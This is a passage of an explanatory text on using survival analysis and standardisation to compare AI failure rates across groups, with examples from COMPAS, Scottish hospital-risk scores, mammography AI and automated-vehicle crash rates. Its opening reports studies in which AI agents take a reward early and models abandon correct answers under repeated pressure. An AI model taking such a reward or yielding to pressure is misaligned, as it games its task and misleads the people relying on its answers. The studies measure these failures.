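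Because time came in steps, they used a discrete version of the hazard model:

$$\log \frac{h_i(t)}{1 - h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta x_i$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes the reward at step $t$, given that it has waited until then, and $\alpha_t$ lets the underlying risk vary from step to step. The result is an odds ratio, which is close to a hazard ratio when failures at any one step are rare.

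About one agent in six took the reward early, and 6.2% of all agents did so at the first opportunity. The *restricted mean survival time*, which is the average time without a failure up to a fixed limit, was 16.47 steps. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. The timing of failures differed by model. GPT-4o-mini had a low, nearly flat hazard, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first two or three steps, and Llama-3.1-8B had an early peak and a second rise near the end. Extra checks at the start of a run would help with Gemini's failures but miss many of Llama's.

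At each step, the odds of taking the reward were 8.65 times as high for agents with a child's persona as for agents with an adult's, and 5.60 times as high for those with an old person's. The personas belonged to the agents, not to users, so these ratios don't measure differences between user groups. Taking the reward may well be part of playing a child convincingly. Bogdanov and colleagues warn against treating the personas as demographic groups.

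In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied how long models stick to a correct answer under pressure. They took nine models' answers to 700 questions, kept the correct ones, and challenged each with up to eight follow-ups, such as an appeal to expert opinion. They treated the first wrong answer as the event and censored conversations that had none after eight rounds. The data covered 36,951 turns. The median time to a wrong answer was 4.1 to 4.6 rounds in high-risk conversations and about eight in low-risk ones. The hazard ratio between the two groups ranged from 1.87 to 2.67 across six statistical models.

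But the hazards were not proportional. An abrupt change of content between prompts raised the risk of a wrong answer by an amount that varied from round to round, so a single hazard ratio is only an average. The researchers preferred *accelerated failure time* models, in which a factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure instead of multiplying the hazard. These had an average squared prediction error of about 0.18, against 0.34 for the Cox models. The Cox models did worse than predicting 50% for every conversation, which would have given 0.25, and non-proportional hazards alone probably don't explain why.

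Bogdanov and colleagues compared models and experimental conditions, while Li and colleagues compared conversations. Nobody seems to have published a survival model of how soon an AI system fails different groups of users. The closest study, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), tested chatbots on 2,160 simulated crises. The odds that a reply improved the situation rather than worsened it were 23.5% lower for elderly users and rose by 14.2% with each later stage of the crisis. The analysis used ordinary logistic regression on separate replies, so it doesn't show how soon each group received its first harmful reply. The users were also simulated, and their demographics explained only 3.1% of the variation in outcomes.

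### Selection among survivors

Comparing hazards can mislead, mainly because the people still at risk become less and less like the people who started. Suppose everyone in group P has a 10% chance each month of a first serious failure, while half of group Q have a 30% chance and the other half 2%. Perhaps the chatbot handles one of Q's two dialects badly, and the company hasn't recorded which dialect each person uses.

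| Month | Hazard in P | Hazard in Q | High-risk share of Q's remaining users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 13.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 10% | 11.5% | 34% |
| 4 | 10% | 9.5% | 27% |
| 12 | 10% | 2.7% | 2% |

By the fourth month Q appears to be the safer group, though nobody's risk has changed. Q's high-risk users have their first failures early and drop out of the calculation, so its later hazard mostly reflects the low-risk half. Which group looks safer therefore depends on the length of the study. Over three months Q has 14.0 first failures per 100 months at risk, against 10 for P, but over a year Q has only 8.6.

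The same arithmetic complicates research on AI agents. Later analyses suggested that an agent's hazard falls during a task, and in 2026 Ord gave up the constant-hazard model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the evidence comes from comparing different tasks. If every task had a constant hazard but some were harder than others, the combined hazard would still appear to fall.

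Selection may also explain the surprising finding in *Time-to-Inconsistency* that conversations with more cumulative drift had a lower hazard. Li and colleagues concluded that models adapt to gradual change. But a conversation has to last to accumulate much drift, and the ones that last are those in which the model was hard to sway from the start. The researchers argue that the effect is real because two kinds of survival model show it, but both kinds use the same conversations and could share the same bias. One of the accelerated models had an error of 0.000 in the final round, which is implausibly low and may mean that its inputs revealed how long each conversation lasted. The paper also defines high-risk conversations as those with the most cumulative drift, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

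### The Black–White mortality crossover

Demographers have argued about this kind of selection for decades. Black Americans have higher death rates than White Americans of the same age for most of their lives, but at very old ages the order reverses. *The Black–White Mortality Crossover* examined 2.3 million deaths among American men. Among those born between 1890 and 1905, Black men were nearly 10% more likely to die at age 75, White men were 8% more likely to die at 95, and the death rates crossed at 86. In *Black-White Mortality Crossover*, an earlier version of the study, Breen describes the leading explanation, that Black Americans who reached old age were unusually robust because they had survived higher risks.

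Others suspect bad data. The study found that misreported ages could not explain the crossover, but missing deaths are a separate problem, because people whose deaths go unrecorded are still counted as alive. NBER's *Unreported Deaths Affect the 'Hispanic Paradox' and the 'Black-White Mortality Crossover'* reports that unrecorded deaths fully explained the crossover in one set of survey data. A crossover in some records therefore doesn't prove selection.

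Unreported failures would have the same effect on AI records. If everyone in a group has a 10% monthly hazard but half of them never report failures, the recorded hazard starts at 5% and falls to 2.4% by the twelfth month. The people who report leave the calculation after their first failure, while those who don't report stay in it as if they had never failed. Unequal reporting can therefore create a false trend over time, in addition to a false gap between groups.

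### The dispute over hazard ratios

In 2010 the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued that selection distorts hazard ratios even in randomised trials. Randomisation makes the two arms alike only at the start. A harmful treatment removes the most susceptible people from its arm faster, so the survivors there are less susceptible than those in the control arm. Hernán's example was a trial of hormone therapy in which the hazard ratio for heart disease fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years, which made a harmful treatment look as if it had become protective.

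*How to interpret hazard ratios* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with an invented trial. Half the patients carry an unknown gene that multiplies their hazard by five, and the treatment halves everyone's hazard. Among all survivors, the hazard ratio starts at 0.5, rises to about 0.73, and returns to 0.5 once nearly all the carriers in both arms have died. A doctor who saw only the middle years would think the treatment was wearing off.

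Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (2025), Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues simulated trials with a hidden risk factor. When fewer than 15% of participants had the event, even a factor that multiplied the hazard by ten weakened the yearly estimates by at most 18% (on the logarithmic scale). They then imitated the hormone trial with a hidden factor that multiplied the hazard by 25. In 6,000 simulations, the final period's ratio never fell as low as 0.70. They suggest that other causes contributed to the trial's result, including the fact that 42% of the women stopped taking the hormones.

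These results are reassuring for rare AI failures, such as mishandled crises, because too few users leave the calculation to change the mix of those who remain. They are less reassuring for everyday errors that most users eventually meet. The simulations also gave both arms the same mix of hidden risk at the start, as randomisation would, but user groups can differ from the outset. If the two halves of group Q had hazards of 18% and 3.6%, only a fivefold difference, Q's average would start at 10.8% and drop below P's 10% in the third month.

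Bartlett and colleagues defend the hazard ratio as a causal measure for a whole population. The ratio compares the hazard among survivors if everyone were treated with the hazard among survivors if nobody were, even though the two sets of survivors would be different people. This defence requires randomisation or enough adjustment for confounders. It is safer to read a hazard ratio between user groups as a description of the users who remain in each group.

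### What to report beside the hazard ratio

Both sides of the dispute recommend showing more than one number. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, who share Hernán's concerns, favour survival curves and the risk by a fixed time. These count everyone who started, so they don't depend on comparing different sets of survivors. For groups P and Q, a report could include:

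| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a failure within 3 months | 27% | 36% |
| Users with a failure within 12 months | 72% | 60% |
| Average months until a failure or the end of the year | 7.2 | 7.0 |

Over a full year, fewer of Q's users have a failure, but those failures come early, so Q's users have slightly less failure-free time on average. The curves cross in the eighth month, so the choice of time limit, like the choice of standard population, can change which group looks better. A company should therefore set the limit in advance. Even the full table doesn't show the split within Q, where 99% of the high-risk half and 22% of the low-risk half have a failure within the year. A company can find that split only if it records the variable that separates the two halves.

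A hazard ratio also doesn't show how common failures are. In one of Dumas and Stensrud's invented trials, a treatment halves the hazard for patients with and without other illnesses. After five years it has prevented a death or relapse in 14.9% of those with other illnesses, but in only 5.8% of those without. *Standardised survival probabilities* points out that a statistically significant hazard ratio can go with a difference in survival too small to matter. Averaging the predicted curves over all users, as regression standardisation does for rates, would give each group an adjusted curve, so readers could see the difference directly.

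The hazard ratio is still a useful, compact summary if the curves show that it is roughly constant. If they don't, analysts can give separate ratios for early and late periods. Sjölander and Dickman (2024) argue in *Why test for proportional hazards—or any other model assumptions?* that formal tests may be unnecessary but that analysts should judge whether the assumption suits their data and question. This advice suits AI companies, whose logs are so large that a test would reject proportional hazards over trivial departures. Reports also need an ordinary failure rate, because these survival methods count only each user's first failure.

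### When the model itself changes

A survival curve usually measures time since a user joined, but developers update their models on calendar dates. Suppose an update cuts the monthly hazard from 4% to 1% for everyone. If most adults joined before the update and most teenagers joined after it, the adults' curve will look worse even though each version serves both ages equally well. Using the calendar date as $t$ in the Cox model solves this, because it compares each user who has a failure with the other users at risk on the same day. If the developer releases the update gradually, the model version has to be a stratum as well.

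Death rates show why comparisons should separate age from calendar date. The rates for Black and White Americans crossed over time as well as at age 86. The CDC's *Erratum* (2017) reports that death rates among Americans aged 65 and over fell by 27% for Black people and 17% for White people between 1999 and 2015, which took the Black rate slightly below the White rate after 2010.

Survivorship can also bias a before-and-after comparison of an AI model. Users who remain when an update arrives have already used the old version without a failure, so their hazard might have fallen even without the update. It is fairer to compare people who joined just after the update with people who joined earlier, matching them on months since joining and using only the earlier group's data from before the update.

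*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) had a similar problem in studying what people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan use the chatbot for, because trends by date mix changes in users' habits with changes in who the users are. The study therefore compared people who had started at different times, and also compared each person's first three active months with their last three. It limited this analysis to 530 users with at least 30 conversations over at least a year. These users had all kept using ChatGPT, so the trends may not hold for people who tried it and gave up.

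## Handle error measures that depend on how common the condition is

The comparison with death rates is weakest for the many AI systems that detect or predict something, such as a tumour or a future hospital admission. The chance that such a system's alarm is false depends on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is in the group. In Whickham, by contrast, a 70-year-old smoker's chance of dying did not depend on how many of the other smokers were old.

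The common measures differ mainly in their denominators:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition whom the tool flags |
| False negative rate | Share of people with the condition whom the tool misses (1 − sensitivity) |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the tool clears |
| False positive rate | Share of people without the condition whom the tool flags (1 − specificity) |
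| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the condition |

Tools that give a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer can also be *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of people who score 30% have the condition, and likewise for every other score. If a tool is calibrated within each group, a given score means the same risk whichever group a person belongs to.

### One detector, two groups

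Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% in both groups, but 20% of group 1 and 5% of group 2 have the condition. For 10,000 people in each group, the results are:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 2,000 | 500 |
| Cases the tool finds | 1,400 | 350 |
| Cases the tool misses | 600 | 150 |
| False alarms | 400 | 475 |
| **Errors as a share of everyone** | 10% | 6.25% |
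| **Positive predictive value** | 78% | 42% |

Group 1 has more errors because the condition is more common there, and the tool misses 30% of people with the condition but wrongly flags only 5% of people without it. Group 2 has less reliable alarms because it has fewer cases to find and more healthy people who can trigger a false alarm. A regulator could therefore conclude that either group is served worse, depending on the measure it uses.

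With $p$ for the base rate, the overall error rate is

$$p \times \text{false negative rate} + (1-p) \times \text{false positive rate}.$$

This is a crude rate with two strata, people who have the condition and people who don't, so direct standardisation works. If 12.5% of both groups had the condition, both would have an error rate of 8.1%. The predictive value is not a simple weighted average, but an analyst can recalculate it for any base rate:

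$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

At 12.5% it would be 67% in both groups. These adjusted figures correctly show that the tool works equally well for both groups, but a doctor deciding whether to operate on a patient from group 2 needs the unadjusted figure, 42%.

When a condition is rare, most alarms are false even if the tool is fairly good. If a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity checked ChatGPT's weekly users for the signs of suicidal planning that OpenAI sees in 0.15% of them, only 2% of the people it flagged would show those signs.

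### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that links the measures:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The identity follows from counting people. Out of $N$ people, the tool correctly flags $Np(1-\text{FNR})$. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones, so the tool wrongly flags $Np(1-\text{FNR})(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ people. Dividing that by the $N(1-p)$ people without the condition gives the false positive rate.

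If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. In the example, the odds of having the condition are 4.75 times as high in group 1 as in group 2. To give group 2 a predictive value of 78% while still finding 70% of its cases, the developer would have to cut the group's false positive rate from 5% to about 1%. If the developer made the same improvement for group 1, that group's predictive value would rise to 94% and the two groups' predictive values would differ again.

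A perfect tool avoids the problem because it makes no errors in any group. A tool that misses some cases but never raises a false alarm can also have the same values across groups on all three measures in the identity. Even then, a larger share of the people it clears will have the condition in the group with the higher base rate.

The conflict can arise even when a tool treats similar people alike. Suppose each person's risk is either 10% or 60%, and a perfectly calibrated tool flags everyone whose risk is 60%.

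| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| People at 10% risk | 80% | 50% |
| People at 60% risk | 20% | 50% |
| Base rate | 20% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 31% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 14% |

Healthy people in group F are three times as likely to get a false alarm as healthy people in group E, because more of them were at high risk but happened not to develop the condition.

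### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, which scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person will reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

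| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both races. Other critics of ProPublica defended COMPAS as calibrated. An analysis in The Washington Post (2016) found that Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend at each of the ten score levels.

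Both sides' figures were correct, and they show the same pattern as groups E and F. The identity shows that if COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white ones, the higher base rate alone would have produced a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants, against 23% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that bringing the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the predictive values equal, would have required COMPAS to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%. Allowing the predictive values to differ a little would make many more combinations of error rates possible, and Chouldechova suggests that this may sometimes be the better choice.

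The gap can do harm even though it was predictable. If judges hold people with high scores in jail, more innocent Black defendants will be locked up, however well calibrated the score is.

Northpointe accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that a regression had already adjusted for them. Among defendants with the same age, gender, criminal history and later record of reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score. Chouldechova ran a similar regression on defendants who did not reoffend. Among them, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before adjustment, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

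Case mix therefore explains only part of the gap in false positives. The rest is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because people with the same outcome can have had different risks, as in groups E and F. But the adjustment could hide some bias, because a person's arrest record is a mediator if police arrest Black people more readily.

ProPublica's other answer was the *likelihood ratio*, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher-risk score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but by its own figures, 59% of white defendants with such a score reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a higher-risk score multiplies a group's starting odds of reoffending. Those odds were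 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so Black defendants with a higher-risk score had the higher risk despite their lower ratio.

The same mistake is easy to make with ProPublica's Cox model, which compared how soon people with different scores reoffended. Among white defendants, the hazard was 3.61 times as high for those with high scores (8 to 10) as for those with low scores. Among Black defendants it was 2.99 times as high. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), and ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently for the two races. The coefficients also give the hazards themselves, here relative to white defendants with low scores:

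| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| High score | 3.95 | 3.61 |

Black defendants had the higher hazard at both levels, but their hazard ratio was smaller because their baseline, the hazard among those with low scores, was a third higher. A report on AI failures could mislead readers in the same way if it gave each user group's hazard ratio without its baseline hazard.

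*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an error in the two-year figures. ProPublica's records ended in April 2016, so anyone scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica removed these people if they had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The Cox model did not need two full years of data because it could treat people with shorter records as censored.

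The correction changed some measures much more than others:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% → 43% | 39% → 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% → 55% | 59% → 49% |
| False positive rate | 45%, unchanged | 23%, unchanged |

False positive rates count only people who did not reoffend, so the 998 extra reoffenders couldn't affect them. The false negative rates barely changed, but only because the extra reoffenders happened to have scores similar to those of the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding still held, but every study that used the data to estimate predictive values got them wrong.

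All of these measures have a further problem because the records show arrests, not crimes. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, that group's recorded base rate will be too high relative to the other's. Some of the other group's apparent false positives will also be people who reoffended without being caught.

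### Hospital admissions in Scotland

Medical risk scores produce the same conflict. Public Health Scotland calculates a score called SPARRA every month for about 80% of the country's population. It estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, and family doctors use it to find patients who might benefit from preventive care. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, tested the version in use since 2012 on the records of 4.3 million people, counting deaths as well as admissions. The score was well calibrated in nearly every group, although the results for ethnic groups are hard to interpret because of gaps in the data.

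The study also reports false positive and false negative rates, but it defines them differently from the rates in the COMPAS dispute. Its false positive rate is the share of people above a cut-off who had no admission, which is one minus the positive predictive value. Its false negative rate is the share of people below the cut-off who did have one. Both rates depend on how common admissions are.

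When a score is calibrated, these shares follow from how the scores are spread. If the people above the cut-off have an average score of 15%, about 85% of them won't be admitted. If their average is 40%, about 60% won't. A group whose members are mostly healthy will therefore have a higher share of false alarms among the people above the cut-off, even though each score is accurate.

False alarms were more common among people under 25 than among those over 65, and in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived. They were also more common among non-white people and residents of rural areas and islands. Thoma and colleagues then adjusted for age, sex and deprivation to remove the part of each gap due to these variables. The gaps in false alarms hardly changed, so most of each gap must have had other causes.

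Adjustment had more effect on the share of low-scoring people who were later admitted. This share was higher in towns than in the countryside, and adjustment narrowed the gap. It was also higher on the mainland than on the islands, but adjustment widened that gap. Islanders are older on average (47, against 43 on the mainland), and missed admissions are more common among old people, so the age difference had probably made the unadjusted gap smaller.

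Thoma and colleagues argue against changing the score to make the error rates equal, because this would make it worse at predicting admissions. Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) describes a heart disease study that supports them. Researchers used data on more than 25,000 patients to compare two ways of adjusting a calculator that helps doctors decide who should take statins. Forcing equal error rates across Black and white men and women led to more patients getting statins they didn't need, and more missing statins they did need, than recalibrating the calculator for each group.

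Calibration can also mislead if doctors act on the score. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, point out that effective treatment makes a good score appear to overestimate risk. Scottish doctors have sometimes had incentives to review patients with SPARRA scores between 40 and 60. Each admission they prevented would appear in the data as a false alarm, so the score would seem less accurate for a group with better access to doctors. Neher and Wolfson propose estimating what would have happened without treatment, which requires good data on who received it and why.

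### False alarms in breast screening

An evaluator can remove the base rate from the comparison by testing a tool only on people without the condition. Nguyen, Ren and colleagues did this in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm* (2024), using a breast-screening algorithm approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. They ran it on scans from 4,855 women who had no cancer diagnosis in the following two years, so every alarm was false. The odds ratios below come from a regression on race, age and breast density. The algorithm's "case score" is its certainty that a scan shows cancer.

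| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio for a false alarm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | White women | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) |
| Asian women | White women | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) |
| Ages 71–80 | Ages 51–60 | 1.9 (1.5–2.5) |
| Ages 41–50 | Ages 51–60 | 0.6 (0.5–0.7) |

The algorithm also gives a risk score for cancer in the coming year. False alarms on this score were more likely for women with extremely dense breasts than for those with fatty breasts (odds ratio 2.8).

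The study included no cancers, so unequal numbers of cancers can't explain these differences. It also couldn't measure sensitivity. The algorithm might find more of the cancers in Black or older women, so the differences don't show that it works worse for them overall. Older women are more likely to have breast cancer, so even a well-calibrated algorithm would probably flag more of them, as in group F.

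Newer results agree better on density than on race. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a research model to tell normal from suspicious patches of mammograms. After adjustment, false alarms were 2.5 times as likely in extremely dense breasts as in fatty ones, but neither race nor age was a significant predictor. They had matched normal and suspicious patches on race and density, which may have kept the model from picking up a racial difference. Their model also differed from the approved product, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

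*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* studied women with previous breast surgery or a marker clip left from a biopsy. Among those with only a clip, the published counts imply a false positive rate of 6.1% for white women and 9.8% for everyone else. These rates are not adjusted for age or breast density.

False positive rates also depend on where the developer sets the threshold for an alarm. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* set the thresholds of three systems using only women aged 40 to 49, then applied those thresholds to women of all screening ages. False positive rates rose by 130% to 232%, while cancer detection rose by only 19% to 36%. A developer that sets a threshold using one user group can therefore cause many errors in other groups without changing the model.

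### Which measures to standardise

Overall error rates and predictive values change with the base rate even if nothing else differs, so they need the most care. The simplest solution for the overall error rate is to publish false positive and false negative rates separately. Reports should give predictive values both unadjusted, for people who have to act on an alarm, and at the same base rate for every group, for people comparing how well the tool works in each one.

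Sensitivity and specificity condition on the true outcome, so a higher base rate doesn't by itself change them. They can still differ between groups because one group's cases are harder to classify. In Woo and colleagues' study, the model recognised 93% of suspicious patches overall but only 81% of those with architectural distortion, a subtle change in the pattern of the tissue. In Scotland, accidents and other external causes made up an unusually large share of the admissions that SPARRA missed among men and people under 25, and accidents can hardly be predicted from medical records. A group whose admissions include more accidents will have a lower sensitivity even if the score predicts each kind of admission equally well in every group.

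Suppose a tool finds 90% of cancers in fatty breasts and 50% of those in dense breasts, in both of two groups of women. If 80% of the first group's cancers are in fatty breasts and 40% of the second's are, the tool's sensitivity is 82% for the first group and 66% for the second. Direct standardisation to an equal mix of fatty and dense breasts gives 70% for both. The weights must describe women *with* cancer, because sensitivity is the share of those women whose cancer the tool finds. Specificity needs separate weights, based on women without cancer.

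In practice there may be too few cases for this. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* reports that an AI system found 77.8% of cancers in non-dense breasts and 63.6% in heterogeneously dense ones. But the 95% interval for non-dense breasts ran from 52.4% to 93.6%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Specificity fell from 96.1% to 93.6%, and these estimates are much more precise because nearly everyone screened is healthy.

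Comparing calibration score by score does not require a common case mix. Comparing a single average over all scores does, because a group with more people at poorly calibrated scores will look worse. Even good calibration does not show whether the developer collected the right information. If SPARRA ignored medical records and gave everyone in a group that group's average risk, it would be perfectly calibrated in every group but useless for deciding which people within a group to help.

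## Judge a real case: crash rates of automated vehicles

Companies and outside researchers have published more thorough adjustments of AI failure rates for automated driving than for any other use of AI. The failures are crashes and the exposure is miles driven. The comparisons are between automated and human driving, or between two modes of the same car, rather than between groups of users. But the same difficulty arises as with user groups, because some miles are much riskier than others and automated cars don't drive a typical mix of them.

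### Autopilot and the freeway

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the miles its cars travelled per crash. One figure covered cars using Autopilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. Another covered cars that people drove themselves with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on. From July 2018 to March 2021, cars using Autopilot had on average 43% fewer crashes per mile than cars with only active safety features on.

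Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimated how much of the 43% this explained. An MIT study found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of miles driven with only active safety features on. A national study of ordinary drivers found that 28% of their miles were on freeways and that they crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

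Tesla gave no separate rates for freeways, so Goodall had to deduce them. If $f$ is Autopilot's freeway crash rate in early 2021, its rate elsewhere is $2.01f$, and the two must average out to the 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles that Tesla reported:

$$0.93f + 0.07 \times 2.01f = 23.9$$

This gives 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. With the national mix of roads, Autopilot's rate would have been 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6. The same steps for the other mode give:

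| Crashes per 100 million miles, early 2021 | Autopilot | Active safety features only |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 23.9 | 48.8 |
| Deduced rate on freeways | 22.3 | 28.6 |
| Deduced rate on other roads | 44.9 | 57.5 |
| **Rate with 28% of miles on freeways** | 38.6 | 49.5 |

(The rounded inputs here give 49.4 for the last figure, but Goodall's table has 49.5.) Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, the average advantage falls from 43% to 10%.

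The adjustment reverses the ranking in two quarters of 2019. In the second quarter, the reported rates were 30.6 for Autopilot and 45.7 for active safety features only, and the adjusted rates were 49.4 and 46.3. In the fourth quarter, the reported rates were 32.6 and 47.6, and the adjusted rates were 52.6 and 48.3. The adjustment multiplies Autopilot's rate by about 1.6 in every quarter and barely changes the other, so Autopilot has the higher adjusted rate whenever its reported rate is less than about 37% below the other.

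Tesla published only the ratio, without the number of crashes or the total miles, so nobody outside the company could calculate a confidence interval for the remaining 10%.

Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, 13% were under 40, compared with 38% of licensed drivers. Drivers under 25 crash far more often than older drivers. Reweighting Tesla's crash rates to match the ages of American drivers raised them by about 11%. The increase is the same for both modes, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. It would matter in a comparison with the general public, but Goodall judged that comparison impossible because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

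### What the adjustment borrowed

Goodall lists five assumptions, all of them needed because Tesla's reports contained so little:

- Teslas in both modes crash 2.01 times as often off freeways, as the ordinary cars in the national study did in 2012–14.
- The MIT study's 28 cars, of which 25 were Teslas with Autopilot, show how owners across the country used it until 2021. Much of the driving was around Boston, and the data date from early 2018.
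- A mile on the same type of road carries the same risk in both modes, even if one mode meets more traffic.
- Roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more are freeways.
- The national study's "severe" and "police-reportable" crashes match those that Tesla counted, in which an airbag or other restraint deployed.

The road shares look fairly reliable, because studies of similar systems in other makes of car found that 81% to 99% of their use was on freeways. The figure of 2.01 is less reliable, and the result depends heavily on it. If crashes had been 2.3 times as frequent off freeways as on them, Autopilot's average advantage would have disappeared.

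The definition of a crash matters just as much. In the national study, crashes in which an airbag deployed were slightly more common on freeways, at 29 per 100 million miles compared with 26 elsewhere. Using these figures would have widened Autopilot's advantage to about 47%. But those rates are based on only about nine crashes, so Goodall had good reason to prefer the broader definition.

Tesla has since published much better data in *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators. It counts more than 12,000 major collisions (those that set off an airbag or another restraint) in 2025 among cars that people drove themselves with active safety features. These collisions were 3.5 times as frequent per mile off highways as on them. If that ratio had held in 2018–21, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate would have been about a third *higher* than the rate with active safety features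 alone. The roads, cars and definitions have changed too much for this to settle the question, but it suggests that any error in Goodall's 10% favoured Autopilot.

### How Waymo calculates what humans would have done

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has far better data. Its cars have no human driver, so nobody switches the automation off when the driving gets difficult. They had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and Waymo publishes both its crashes and its mileage.

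The human crash rates come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them for a comparison. It then divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each one by the miles that Waymo drives there. If its cars drive most of their miles in a busy centre, the benchmark mostly reflects the human crash rate there.

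This is indirect standardisation, though it isn't called that, with human drivers as the reference group and places as the strata. The table covers crashes in which anyone was injured, inside or outside the Waymo car. The crash counts come from rounded rates, so they are approximate.

| | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human crashes per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo's crashes | Observed ÷ expected |
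|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 | 0.29 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 | 0.10 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 | 0.35 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 | 0.16 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 | 0.13 |
| **All** | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 |

Waymo therefore reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. It doesn't publish a separate result for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for one to be statistically meaningful.

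The human benchmarks vary much more between cities than Waymo's own rates do. People have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile on the streets Waymo uses in San Francisco as on those it uses in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the expected crashes, so it dominates the overall result. If Waymo drove only in Los Angeles, at its current crash rate there, its headline figure would be 65% instead of 82%. A national benchmark would hide these differences between cities, and Waymo advises against using one.

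A comparison can also go wrong if the two rates count different things. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Comparing it with 1.9 would make an average fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

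### Crashes that nobody reports

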